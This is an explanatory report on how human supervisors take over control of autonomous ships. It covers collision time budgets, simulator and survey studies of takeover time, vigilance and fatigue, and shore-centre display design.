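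Stopping would not help the carrier much, because the other ship would keep coming. If the carrier went full astern at 6 miles, the two would meet after about 14 minutes instead of 12, with the carrier still making 5 knots. So if shallow water rules out a turn to starboard, the eight-minute figure no longer applies, and the designer has to calculate the time available from a manoeuvre the ship can make there.

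### A fast boat and a stationary craft

A boat travelling at 20 knots covers 10.3 metres a second, so it reaches a stationary craft 300 metres away in about 29 seconds. If the takeover takes 20 seconds, the operator has 9 seconds and 94 metres left to avoid a collision.

Whether that is enough depends on the boat. Suppose it must move 20 metres sideways to pass clear and has a turning radius of 40 metres. The turn takes about four seconds, plus one for the helm to take effect. With a total link delay of two seconds, the time budget is 22 seconds. A 20-second takeover leaves two seconds to spare, while a 25-second takeover ends in a collision.

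The supervisor could also try to stop the boat. If it loses one metre per second of speed every second, it stops in 53 metres, and the budget is again about 22 seconds. If it slows half as quickly, it needs 106 metres, which cuts the budget to 17 seconds, too short for a 20-second takeover. Determining whether that takeover is fast enough for this boat therefore requires measuring how the boat stops.

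The simplest way to get more time is to go slower. At 10 knots the boat takes 58 seconds to cover the 300 metres. Subtracting nine seconds for the slower turn and two for the link leaves 47 seconds for the takeover, more than double the time available at the higher speed.

Shyshova, Jiang and Söffker (2025), in *Real-Time Controlled Safety Metric for Use in Autonomous Systems of Safety Relevance*, propose software that makes this adjustment automatically. It estimates how reliably an inland vessel's sensors can detect objects in current conditions and sets the speed, and therefore the braking distance, to match. They designed it to keep the vessel safe without human intervention, but it should also help with takeovers. Fog or rain that makes detection less reliable also tends to delay the alarm, and the supervisor regains some of the lost time if the vessel has already slowed down.

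### Touching the controls and knowing what to do

Most research on takeover time concerns cars, and some of its terms have different meanings for ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of that research, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. This interval is also called "takeover reaction time". In the car literature, the time budget ends when the automation disengages. An autonomous ship may keep steering throughout the takeover, so its budget ends at the last useful manoeuvre.

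A supervisor can make a conscious input before she understands the situation. For example, a supervisor ashore might look up 3 seconds after the alarm and press the button for manual control at 6 seconds. At 50 seconds she works out that the echo ahead is a trawler with its nets out, and at 70 seconds she orders a turn. Her takeover time is 6 seconds under the definition used for cars, but ship collisions need a definition that measures the time to her first informed input, which here is 70 seconds.

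The extra time a person needs to understand the situation after pressing the takeover button doesn't matter when the two large ships meet head-on with eight minutes available, but it decides the outcome for the fast boat. A designer who tested only how quickly the person pressed the button would approve a takeover that leaves them in charge of the boat without knowing which way to turn.

The time people need to take control varies widely, even in simple takeovers. Claims Journal (2017) reported that drivers in a study by Eriksson and Stanton needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, and that those busy with another task took longer. Designers should therefore allow for the whole range of times and not just the mean or median. This also applies to ships, where a time limit long enough for the average supervisor could still be too short for a third of them. The drivers' times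 themselves don't transfer to ships, since a driver who looks up usually sees the problem through the windscreen, while a supervisor may have to work out the courses of several vessels from a chart.

### Takeover times in ship simulators

Far fewer experiments have been done on ships. Olena Shyshova and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen have worked on the question for highly automated inland vessels. A publication list from the university, *Kurzvita / CV*, includes three conference papers on it from 2024. The one on takeover time presents first results, according to its title.

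Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, cite that paper and a Norwegian-led simulator study together for takeover times of "around or more than 20 seconds". They add that both studies assume the person taking over is already in the control room. Anyone called from elsewhere needs longer, so 20 seconds is closer to a minimum than to a typical value, and it would be a mistake to design an alarm that gives only that much warning.

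The other study, *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024), used a simulated shore control centre for milliAmpere2, a full-scale research ferry. The researchers first listed the errors a person could make while taking over to avoid a collision. Participants then took over under conditions that varied in the time available, the complexity of the task, whether a warning came beforehand, and how bored and how experienced the participants were. From the results, the researchers built a Bayesian network, a model that links each condition to the probability of each error.

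The time available had the largest effect on performance, followed by task complexity and the early warning. Boredom made a significant difference only in combination with the time available, and experience made none. The result for experience is not a good reason to hire beginners, because an experiment can easily miss a real effect.

Cheng and colleagues chose how much time each participant got. Takeover times from such an experiment partly reflect the limits its designers set, because anyone who takes longer than the limit has failed. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* describes another simulator study that limited people's time, to either 20 or 60 seconds. To find out how long people need, researchers have to let some of them take as long as they like.

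The feasibility test is also only a minimum, because available time has such a strong effect. A supervisor who can take over in 20 seconds passes the test whether she has 21 seconds or three minutes, but evidence from Cheng and colleagues suggests she is more likely to make a mistake with 21 seconds. An approving authority should ask for a margin, and should ask how often people choose the wrong manoeuvre as well as how often they are late.

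### What ship's masters say they need

Wróbel and colleagues studied a takeover that already happens on ordinary ships, when an officer on watch runs into difficulty and calls the master (the captain) to the bridge. From the master's point of view, the ship has been running by itself, and he has to find out quickly what is wrong, decide what to do, and perhaps take control.

Forty-seven master mariners, who are licensed to command a ship, answered an online questionnaire. Thirty-eight had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers. Collision threats were the most common reason, followed by technical failures. All 47 estimated how long they would need to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

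| Situation | Average time needed | Average time budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency, general estimate | 2.9 min | |
| Routine call, general estimate | 6.1 min | |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

On average, the masters had about five minutes left even in the worst call they could remember. But the averages don't show the cases that matter most. Nine of the 47 masters said they would need five minutes in an emergency. A container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 miles in that time. The longest estimates were 30 minutes for a routine call and 10 minutes for an emergency, which would be too long if the master had only eight.

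Wróbel and colleagues conclude that masters respond in much the same way however urgent the call is, because they learn how urgent it is only when they reach the bridge. That may be right, but a master may also have one figure in mind for such calls, "about three minutes", and give it whichever call the questionnaire asks about. Nobody measured the response times. Masters estimated them from memory, and they have reasons to remember themselves as quick.

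The paper's abstract mentions traffic density, weather and fatigue as factors that might matter, but the results report only how experience relates to the time needed. The correlation was −0.007, which means there was almost no linear relationship. Veteran masters did not claim to be any faster than newer ones. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' simulator study, although they observed performance rather than asking people how fast they were. The effects of traffic, weather and fatigue remain open, so a designer shouldn't assume that three minutes applies to a tired master in a crowded strait.

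The sample is small, and only 37 of the masters answered every question. The researchers spread the invitation through companies and seafarers' associations and asked recipients to pass it on, so nobody knows how many people ignored it. They say the sample is hardly representative.

### From a cabin to a desk ashore

An operator in a remote operations centre is already at the screens and has no walk to the bridge. However, the time the operator needs to understand the situation can't be worked out by subtracting the walk from the survey's three minutes. The survey question covered both reaching the bridge and understanding the situation, while the paper's discussion says that the masters' times leave out the walk. Even if the times include it, there is no separate figure for it.

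The master also had an officer who steered the ship and watched the other vessel while he was on his way, and who could then explain the problem in a few sentences. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters rated the handover from that officer as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective. Eleven called the alarms ineffective. An operator ashore who takes over from software has only alarms and messages to go on.

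The operator ashore also knows less than a master who has been on the ship for weeks and has felt the weather all day. Schipper and Hijdra point out that he can't look out of a window, hear the ship or feel how it moves, and depends on cameras instead. If he was busy with another vessel, he may first have to find out which ship is calling and where it is.

For an operator who has been following the one ship in question, the simulator figure of 20 seconds or more is the nearest evidence. For one who has been doing something else at the same desk, no published figure fits well. Three minutes is a more prudent starting assumption than 20 seconds, and operators may turn out to be quicker or slower. The choice between the two decides which alarms are any use:

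| Takeover time | Large ships head-on, alarm at 6 miles (8 min) | Same, alarm at 3 miles (2 min) | Boat at 20 knots, 300 metres away (22 s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | in time | in time | 2 seconds to spare |
| 3 minutes | in time | too late | too late |
| 10 minutes | too late | too late | too late |

The survey applies best to a ship whose bridge is empty for part of the voyage while an officer rests nearby, which is the arrangement Wróbel and colleagues have in mind. The officer would have to walk to the bridge and take over without having followed the situation. The survey's results are probably still too optimistic for this case, because no colleague would be on the bridge to explain what is happening. With the one- to two-minute window of the Norwegian experiment, the ship would already be turning when an officer who needs three minutes arrived.

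The shipowner Polaris is to supply response times for the unmanned-bridge study. These will be much more useful if someone records separately when the officer reaches the bridge, when he first touches the controls, and when he gives an order he can explain. The time he takes to reach the bridge depends on where his cabin is, and an owner can shorten it by giving him a cabin closer to the bridge. The time between first touching the controls and giving that order depends on how quickly he can make sense of the traffic.

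## Staying ready while nothing happens

An officer steering around another ship knows its course, its speed and how he plans to avoid it, because he has just worked these out. A supervisor has to keep track of the same things by watching software do the work, and on most shifts it makes no difference whether she does. Suppose one encounter in 200 needs a human, as in the earlier false-alarm example, and a supervisor sees ten encounters a shift. She would then be needed about once every 20 shifts. If the navigation system improves until only one encounter in 1,000 needs a human, that falls to once every 100 shifts, or about twice a year for someone who works full time.

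### What long quiet periods do to a supervisor

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts. He had people watch a pointer for two hours and report when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

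Crews on ordinary ships already spend some of their time monitoring automation. In *Maritime malaise*, Linington (2019) describes a study in which members of the French Society for Maritime Medicine warn that automation is turning seafarers into "machine minders" and that monotonous work may make them less vigilant and accidents more likely. Unlike operators on shore, those seafarers can walk around the ship and look at the sea. Man and Persson, who study shore centres for electrified ferries, describe a bigger change, from controlling a ship directly to supervising its automation.

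Even wide-awake people can miss things. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. *Gorillas on a boat* (2023) discusses this effect, called inattentional blindness, in relation to supervisors of autonomous vessels, whose job depends on noticing the unexpected. A supervisor concentrating on whether a ferry will clear a barge could overlook a kayak in plain view on the same screen.

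Supervisors' skills can also fade over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the tasks designers couldn't automate and removes the daily practice that would prepare them for those tasks. The supervisor with two real problems a year gets two chances to practise, both on cases the software couldn't handle. She may have learned to handle ships as a bridge officer, but her successor may never have worked on a bridge. No published ship study seems to have followed supervisors long enough to measure how fast these skills fade.

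Even a skilled and alert supervisor starts at a disadvantage when she takes over from the software. Unlike an officer who had been steering, she has to find out what the ship is doing and why before she can improve on it.

### The experiment in Trondheim

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, by Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), reports a simulator experiment on several of these difficulties. The 32 participants supervised a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Sixteen were licensed navigators who worked on Norwegian coastal ferries, and 11 of them were certified to command ships of any size. The other 16 regularly played video games.

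The researchers varied five factors, each with two settings:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | navigator | gamer |
| Monitoring before the problem | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Vessels to supervise | one | three |
| Time available | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Decision support | present | absent |

Each participant had to take control twice. The first takeover was system-requested, and the second was supervisor-initiated.

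Cheng and colleagues, who used data from the same experiment for their reliability study, describe a canal scenario in which a boat comes within 40 metres of the ferry and the ferry stops to let it pass. This puts the ferry in the path of a second boat travelling at about 5 knots. The ferry's software can handle one boat, but the supervisor is responsible when there are two, and the second boat will hit the ferry if nobody acts. At that speed, the second boat starts about 51 metres away in the 20-second version and about 154 metres away in the 60-second version.

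This is a good test of the out-of-the-loop problem because the ferry has behaved correctly towards the first boat. A supervisor who sees it stop might reasonably conclude that it has the situation under control, but she has to notice that this time stopping has created the danger.

Performance was worse when participants supervised three vessels, had only 20 seconds or lacked decision support. Those who monitored for 30 minutes were more bored than those who monitored for five, but this had only minor effects on their performance. Navigators and gamers both brought useful skills, and neither group performed better. The abstract doesn't give effect sizes, so the numbers below come from Cheng and colleagues. Both papers draw on the same 32 people, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

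The two takeovers are hard to compare because every participant did them in the same order. By the second, participants had already practised and knew that the ferry could get into trouble. A supervisor who has gone three months without a real problem has neither advantage.

The result for three vessels may also partly reflect heavier traffic. According to Cheng and colleagues, participants with one ferry watched fewer than ten boats, while those with three ferries watched 15. The experiment can't separate the effect of extra ferries from that of extra traffic, so an owner can't use it to estimate how much worse one supervisor would do with three ships in an empty sea.

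Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels at once in realistic conditions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* nevertheless describes a "six-ships concept" for open water with little traffic, in which the operator spends about ten minutes of every hour on each ship and leaves it unwatched for the other 50. In the crossing example, the closest approach came 19 minutes after the ships were 5 miles apart. If such an encounter began at a random moment, there would be a 52 percent chance that it started and ended while the supervisor was watching other ships, and she would then depend entirely on an alarm.

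### From a list of errors to probabilities

Cheng and colleagues used the simulator to estimate how likely a supervisor is to make each kind of error. Reliability analysts usually get such figures from accident records or expert opinion, but autonomous ships have hardly any accident records.

They began by diagramming how an encounter can unfold, depending on factors such as whether one or two boats are on a collision course, whether an alarm sounds and whether the operator detects the danger. Each path ends in a collision, a near miss or a safe outcome. They then broke the operator's part into seven basic tasks: monitoring the screens, detecting possible dangers, noticing the alarm, pressing the takeover button, assessing the collision risk, choosing a strategy and steering with the joystick. Failing at any of them is a possible human error.

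The experiment measured only five of the seven errors. The researchers assumed that nobody failed at monitoring or missed an alarm, because they had made sure participants could see and hear the takeover request and had told them to keep watching the screens. A bored supervisor seems most likely to make those two errors. The small effect of monitoring time therefore applies to people who were still looking at the screen, and the experiment didn't measure how many would have stopped looking.

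The measures for the remaining tasks were:

- whether participants had noticed the danger in advance, which the researchers asked in an interview;
- whether they switched from automatic to manual control before the available time ran out;
- whether both boats were still more than a minimum distance away at that moment;
- whether they had a plan for avoiding the collision and followed it, which also came from the interview;
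- how close the boats came while the participant was steering.

The minimum distance was 15.4 metres, the combined length of the ferry and the other boat. A boat at 5 knots covers that in six seconds. This minimum makes the 20-second version harder than it sounds, because with the ferry stopped, the second boat comes within 15.4 metres after about 14 seconds. A participant who pressed the button at 17 seconds was in time but already too close.

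The researchers then tested whether each factor affected each measure. For taking control in time, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect) was below 0.0001 for available time. It was 0.007 for the "pre-warning" (an on-screen request to take over), 0.035 for "task complexity" (the combination of ferries and traffic), 0.16 for monitoring time and 0.99 for experience.

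The researchers drew an arrow from a factor to a measure wherever the p-value was below 0.05. They left out experience because it had no arrows. Further arrows lead from the measures to two outcomes, how well the person took over and how well the person then steered. In the resulting Bayesian network, each item has a table of probabilities that depend on the items with arrows pointing to it.

The probabilities are simple fractions, the number of trials with a given result divided by all trials in the same conditions. This is the table for taking control in time:

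| Time available | Ferries and traffic | Warning | Took control in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | one ferry, light traffic | yes | 100% |
| 20 seconds | one ferry, light traffic | no | 75% |
| 20 seconds | three ferries, heavy traffic | yes | 75% |
| 20 seconds | three ferries, heavy traffic | no | 0% |
| 60 seconds | either | either | 100% |

In the easiest 20-second condition, everyone took control in time. But the measurement stopped when the participant pressed the button, so these percentages don't measure how long people needed to work out what to do.

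The network combines the tables by multiplying. With 20 seconds available, and the other conditions equally likely, the average of the four rates in the table is 62.5 percent. An adequate takeover also requires both boats to be far enough away, and the network's final figure of 19.5 percent implies that this happened about 31 percent of the time:

0.625 × 0.3125 = 0.195

Tripling the available time to 60 seconds eliminated late takeovers, but the chance of an adequate takeover was still only 69 percent. In the other 31 percent of cases, at least one boat was already within the minimum distance when the participant pressed the button to take control.

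Averaged over the two time limits, supervisors have a 31 percent chance of failing to take over in time with three ferries in heavy traffic, and a 6 percent chance with one ferry in light traffic. The network gives steering after the takeover a 12 percent chance of being adequate, a 75 percent chance of being inadequate and a 13 percent chance of failure, meaning a collision. Adequate steering required both a plan and enough distance from both boats throughout, so many of the inadequate performances still avoided a collision.

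Bayes' rule also lets the researchers work backwards from a failure to its probable conditions. If both the takeover and the steering fail, the network gives a 100 percent probability that only 20 seconds were available, 85 percent that there were three ferries and 75 percent that there was no warning. These figures assume that each setting was equally common, as it was in the laboratory. A real shore centre where supervisors nearly always have several minutes would have far fewer failures, and it would need to enter its own frequencies into the network before using any of the network's totals.

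The same backward calculation gives a 55 percent probability that the supervisor had been monitoring for five minutes rather than 30. If boredom had caused the failures, this figure should be below 50 percent. The steering table shows the same pattern. Among participants with 20 seconds, half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes kept enough distance from both boats, compared with none of those who had monitored for five. With 60 seconds, the shares were 33 percent after 30 minutes of monitoring and 25 percent after five. The groups are too small to conclude that boredom helps, but the direction of these results doesn't fit the researchers' explanation that long monitoring reduces perception and situation awareness.

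### What 32 people can show about five factors

Five factors with two settings each produce 32 combinations, one for each participant. Comparing the average result of everyone who had 20 seconds with that of everyone who had 60 shows the effect of available time, because the other factors roughly cancel out. This design works well with few participants when an effect is large, and the effect of available time was very large.

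An experiment with 16 people in each group will usually detect a difference of about one standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals) but will often miss one half that size. The p-value of 0.99 for experience means that navigators and gamers had almost identical averages on that measure, but a true difference of up to about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction is still compatible with the data.

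The task also limits what this comparison can show about experience. Participants used a joystick to move a small 3-knot ferry away from two boats in a canal. Gamers are good with joysticks, and the task made little use of a navigator's knowledge of the COLREGs and of how a loaded ship turns. That knowledge would matter much more on an ore carrier that needs more than four minutes to turn through 90 degrees.

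Cheng and colleagues ran 25 tests, one for each pairing of five factors with five measures. At a significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce one or two positive results. They found ten, so most of the effects are probably real. A stricter threshold of 0.01 is often used to account for testing five factors on one measure. Available time and the warning still have significant effects on taking control in time at that threshold, but task complexity doesn't.

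The individual rows of the probability table are much weaker evidence. The 20-second and 60-second conditions have four rows each when written out in full, which puts only four of the 32 people in each row, or eight trials if both of a person's takeovers count. If all four people succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If all eight trials succeed, it could still be as high as 31 percent. A designer who copies "100 percent" into a safety case would be claiming far more than the experiment supports.

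If the trials were evenly spread, the table also implies six late takeovers with four trials per row and 12 with eight, but the paper reports that ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control. Uneven groups might explain the difference, but anyone reusing these probabilities should ask the researchers for the underlying counts.

Findings about combinations of factors are the least reliable. The abstract of the 2023 preprint of *Human factor influences* reports that skill affected performance in combination with the number of vessels and with decision support, and that gamers did better. The published abstract omits this and reports that neither group excelled. An operator shouldn't recruit or reject gamers because of a combined effect that is missing from the published abstract.

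### Whether half an hour can stand for a night watch

The researchers chose 5 and 30 minutes because psychological studies suggest that people stay vigilant for about 5 minutes and have probably lost some vigilance after 20 to 30. Thirty minutes therefore covers roughly the start of the decline, but a watch on a ship commonly lasts four hours, and one runs from midnight to four in the morning.

In *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested six postgraduate navigation students for four hours at a time. Each student sailed a simulated container ship by remote control out of the port of Yantian in Shenzhen and back, once from 8:00 to 12:00 and once from 19:00 to 23:00. Every 25 minutes, they went to another room for five minutes to rate their sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), rate their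 workload and do reaction tests.

Sleepiness rose for about an hour and a half in the daytime and two hours at night, then levelled off. An experiment that ends after 30 minutes misses most of that rise. Average sleepiness was 2.9 by day and 4.7 at night, with the night figure near the middle of the scale. Workload ratings were also higher at night (44 versus 36), though the voyage was the same.

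At night, participants took about 62 milliseconds longer to respond to a sound and about 44 milliseconds longer when they had to choose between responses. Their simple reactions to a visual signal were not significantly slower. A 62-millisecond delay doesn't matter even in a 20-second takeover, but it suggests that participants were less alert. Working out which of two boats is about to hit the ferry is much harder than reacting to a beep, and nobody measured how much longer that takes when someone is sleepy.

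A night watch probably has a larger effect than Li and colleagues found. Their night session ended at 23:00, several hours before people are usually sleepiest. Participants were steering the ship, something happened every half-hour, and they regularly got up and walked to another room, whereas a supervisor at 3:30 in the morning may have had nothing to do since midnight. But steering for four hours is also tiring, so a passive supervisor might be less worn out and more bored. The study had only six participants, all men, with an average age of about 25, so it can't show how an older captain would cope.

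The two experiments don't justify treating monitoring time as a minor issue. The Trondheim experiment tested takeovers after too short a wait, and Li and colleagues tested long sessions without any takeovers from automation. Porathe's operator readiness levels would need a maximum response time for, say, the third hour of a night shift, and neither study provides one. To get it, researchers would have to let supervisors monitor for hours at night with nothing happening, then give them an unexpected emergency. Each participant would provide only one good measurement, because the next emergency would be less of a surprise, so this research would be slow and expensive.

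### Warnings, shifts and side tasks

Advance warning has the best experimental support. When participants had 20 seconds to take control, a warning raised the share who did so in time from 75 to 100 percent with one ferry, and from zero to 75 percent with three. When they had 60 seconds, everyone took control in time with or without the warning. A designer should first try to give the supervisor more time, for instance by making the ship slow down earlier, and rely on the warning where that isn't possible. Cheng and colleagues don't mention any false warnings in their sessions, and the benefit would probably shrink for a supervisor who gets ten false warnings for every real one.

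The evidence on shift length supports caution more than any particular limit. Since sleepiness levelled off after 90 minutes to two hours, an operator could start by limiting continuous monitoring to about an hour, then having the supervisor swap desks with a colleague who does other work. Short breaks, which Li and colleagues recommend, may not be enough. Their participants left the controls every 25 minutes and still grew sleepier, although they spent the breaks taking tests rather than resting. After each swap, the new supervisor has to learn the traffic around each ship, so it's better to swap when traffic is light than at a fixed time that might fall in the middle of an encounter.

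Cheng and colleagues suggest giving supervisors suitable activities to keep them attentive. They base this on research with drivers of automated cars and didn't test it on the ferry. But in other car research, drivers who were busy with another task needed longer to take over. The choice of activity probably matters a great deal. Paperwork or a film might keep a supervisor awake but draw her eyes away from the traffic. Having her predict which vessel will next come within a mile, check the answer and note what the ship plans to do about it would be more useful. That would keep her attention on the traffic and give her some practice in judging encounters when the software doesn't need her help.

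Ships already have a bridge navigational watch alarm to check that the officer on watch is awake. It sounds if he doesn't press a button or otherwise respond at set intervals, which are between 3 and 12 minutes under the IMO's standard. A shore centre can easily copy it, but a person can press a button without looking at the traffic. Asking the supervisor to click on the vessel that will pass closest would take a few seconds longer, and a wrong answer would reveal, before any emergency, that she had lost track of the traffic.

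## Building a picture of the traffic after the alarm

An alert supervisor may know nothing about the traffic around a ship when its alarm sounds, because she was watching a different ship. She has to build her situation awareness from screens while the vessels keep moving. Six questions cover most collision situations. The table lists them in order of urgency, with the level of situation awareness and the sources for each.

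| Question | Level | Where the answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is in control now? | Perception | Mode indicator on the workstation |
| Which vessel is the threat, and when does it arrive? | Perception and projection | Radar, AIS |
| Who must give way? | Understanding | Radar for the angles, cameras for the type of vessel and the visibility |
| Where is there room to turn? | Projection | Chart for the depth, radar and cameras for other traffic |
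| What will the other vessels do? | Projection | Radar tracks, radio, sound signals |
| What is missing from the display? | Perception | Comparison of all these sources |

The supervisor first needs to know who controls the ship, because one who is wrong about this may wait for a turn that nobody is going to make. It may not be enough to know whether the ship or the supervisor has control. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype shore centre for MUNIN, a European Union project on unmanned bulk carriers. Its screens distinguish a mode in which the ship only follows a set track at a set speed from one in which it also manoeuvres to avoid collisions. On a chart, the ship's movement looks the same in both modes until another vessel gets in the way.

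The supervisor also needs to know whether the rudder and engine still respond. In *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam disabled both during a simulated approach to port. The navigation students on the bridge noticed within seconds and understood the situation throughout, but the ship was moving and turning too fast for anyone to prevent the collision.

To find the threat, the supervisor looks for the vessel with a small CPA distance and a short TCPA, which may not be the nearest one. Radar measures another vessel's distance and direction from the ship. An AIS display calculates them from the ship's own satellite position and the position the other vessel broadcasts. AIS also gives the vessel's name, which helps the supervisor call it by radio.

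Which vessel must give way can depend on what the other vessel is doing. Its crew enters a status such as "engaged in fishing" into the AIS by hand and may forget to change it. A camera can show what the vessel is doing if it appears large enough in the image. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a 12-metre fishing boat 1.2 miles away is about five pixels long. The supervisor has to zoom in, and she can't see the rest of the traffic on that camera while she does.

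The room a ship has to turn depends on the depth of the water, the other traffic and how the ship handles. An area that looks empty on radar may contain a sandbank.

A vessel's radar track over the last few minutes shows whether it has begun to turn. Its officer may also use the radio or whistle to announce what the vessel is doing. Under Rule 34, one short blast means the vessel is turning to starboard, and five or more mean the officer doubts that the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision. A supervisor ashore hears the whistle only if the autonomous ship has microphones and relays the sound.

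The question of what is missing comes last because it takes the longest to answer, but a mistake here can make the other answers wrong. In another exercise, Palbar Misas and colleagues had students sail past Land's End in a bridge simulator while the ship's GPS position drifted by 300 metres every two minutes.

 

Palbar Misas and colleagues found that the students, who worked in groups of five or six, took eight minutes on average to notice the drift. By then the displayed position was 1.2 kilometres out, and the radar picture on their screens no longer matched the coastline on the electronic chart. Even those who noticed within three minutes struggled to tell which direction the position had moved, and several groups didn't think of checking it against radar or the gyrocompass. The watch lasted only ten minutes, so the exercise couldn't have recorded an average much longer than eight. The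 researchers expect experienced mariners to check other sources sooner, but a supervisor ashore may not have four or five colleagues looking at the same screens.

Such a drift would also distort the collision figures. Three hundred metres in two minutes is a false speed of 4.9 knots. In the crossing example, an eastward drift at that speed would make the CPA distance calculated from AIS 1.23 miles, when the real distance is 0.26 miles. Radar would still give 0.26, because it measures the other ship's relative movement without using satellite positions. A supervisor can catch this error in seconds by comparing the two figures for the same ship, and software could make the comparison continuously.

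### Ship sense

An officer on the bridge gets part of the answer to these questions without looking for it. He feels the ship roll, pitch and slam into waves, hears the engines, and can look from one side to the other in a second. He also has a feel for the ship's inertia, so he knows how it will respond when he puts the rudder over. Researchers call the resulting skill "ship sense". Man and colleagues describe it as keeping the ship in harmony with its surroundings, using what the officer sees and feels, his instruments, and his knowledge and experience.

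A supervisor ashore can't feel the ship roll. A sensor can send her the roll angle, but she has to think to check it, whereas an officer on board can hardly ignore a heavy roll. The students in the Plymouth workshop expected to miss sound, smell and feel, and doubted whether they could trust the technology that replaced these senses. Man and Persson's *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* also lists the loss of bodily cues, for engineers as well as navigators, along with frequent switching between vessels, fragmented screens and unreliable connections.

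Some of an experienced officer's knowledge is very local. Porathe recounts a family story about his great-grandfather, who commanded a coastal steamer in the 1930s. At Islandsberg on the Swedish west coast, westerly storms drove breaking waves against a cliff. The captain knew that 40 to 50 metres from the cliff, the incoming and reflected waves cancelled each other out and left smooth water. A supervisor looking at a chart would see a ship dangerously close to the cliff.

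Ship sense probably matters most for judging whether the ship has room to turn, especially in heavy seas or shallow water. In a crossing on calm, open water, radar and a chart give the supervisor most of what they need. Nobody in the MUNIN trials or the Plymouth workshop sailed the same encounter with and without the missing cues, so neither study measured the effect of losing them.

### The MUNIN trials

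Man and colleagues tested the MUNIN shore centre over two days with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. They had spent an average of ten years at sea and had about two hours to get used to the system. The supervisor, whom the project called the "operator", watched six simulated ships. Each ship had a dashboard with nine panels for subjects such as sailing, and each panel showed a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow meant that something needed attention, and red meant a critical situation that the ship couldn't correct by itself.

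A supervisor who needed help asked a coordinator, who fetched a captain or an engineer. The captain made the final decision. For precise steering, the captain and the supervisor were expected to move to a separate room that had a joystick and a projected chart.

The participants went through five scenarios: two engine faults, heavy weather, precise manoeuvring, and a possible collision with a ship that broke the COLREGs. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers filmed them and held interviews after each scenario.

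The first difficulty was noticing the problem. Sometimes the system raised no alarm when it should have, and one supervisor missed an alarm because he was absorbed in other tasks. "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it," a participant said. Other alarms came too late because the designers had set the limits badly.

After seeing an alarm, participants found it hard to judge how serious it was. A red flag showed that something was wrong, but not how fast it was getting worse. One participant said things happened quickly and that he had no sense of urgency. Others wanted cameras and sound from the ship so they could check what the screens showed.

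In the collision scenario, the supervisor thought he could solve the problem himself and later admitted, "I called the captain late." No rule specified when he had to call. The captain had the final say but arrived knowing less than anyone else in the room, and he had to learn the situation from a conversation and shared screens before he could decide anything.

The collision scenario ran only once, with one supervisor and one captain, so it can't show how often such delays would occur. Some of the software was unfinished, which may explain some of the missing and late alarms. The captain's problem would probably remain in a finished system, though, because it comes from how the centre divided the work. An operator can reduce it by letting the supervisor act alone in an emergency, or by requiring a call to the captain at the first yellow flag. With the second option, the captain would make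 many unnecessary trips to the screen.

Man and colleagues recommend that alarms ashore come earlier than on a bridge and show the trend. A supervisor facing a collision risk would learn more from "CPA distance 0.5 miles and falling" than from a red flag. They also warn against simply copying a ship's bridge in an office, since bridge instruments were designed for someone who could also look out of the window.

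### Displays for getting back into the loop

The supervisor can recognise a sailing boat or a trawler on camera, but she can't easily judge its distance. The map shows distances and courses but reduces both vessels to symbols. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes sketches for the AutoFerry project at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) that address this by putting a 360-degree camera view next to a map combining radar, AIS and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It also reports that 11 of 32 participants favoured 360-degree cameras, so that they wouldn't have to keep changing the camera angle, and that five wanted large displays showing all their vessels at once. However, people don't always perform better with the display they prefer.

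The review also covers a system that gives beginner navigators spoken prompts about the situation. Its developers tested it in a simulator and measured situation awareness directly, by stopping the simulation and questioning participants on all three levels. The prompts improved the beginners' awareness and decisions. Speech lets a supervisor keep her eyes on the traffic, but it could also drown out a radio call.

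Porathe intends his alarm display, which shows a countdown and the ship's plan, for decisions one to ten minutes ahead, and leaves faster decisions to the software. To be useful, the display has to leave out some of the available readings, because a supervisor who gets all of them has to search for the few she needs.

Porathe also proposes a way to maintain the traffic picture when the data link fails for a short time. The remote operations centre would run a copy of the ship's decision software, fed with the same data. If the link dropped, the copy would continue from the last known situation and show the supervisor what the ship was probably doing. He expects this simulation to go out of date soon after the link fails. If another vessel at 10 knots turned 30 degrees just after the failure, its predicted position would be wrong by 160 metres after one minute and 800 metres after five. The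 display would need to mark predicted positions clearly, or the supervisor could mistake them for measurements. Porathe has not tested this idea with users either.

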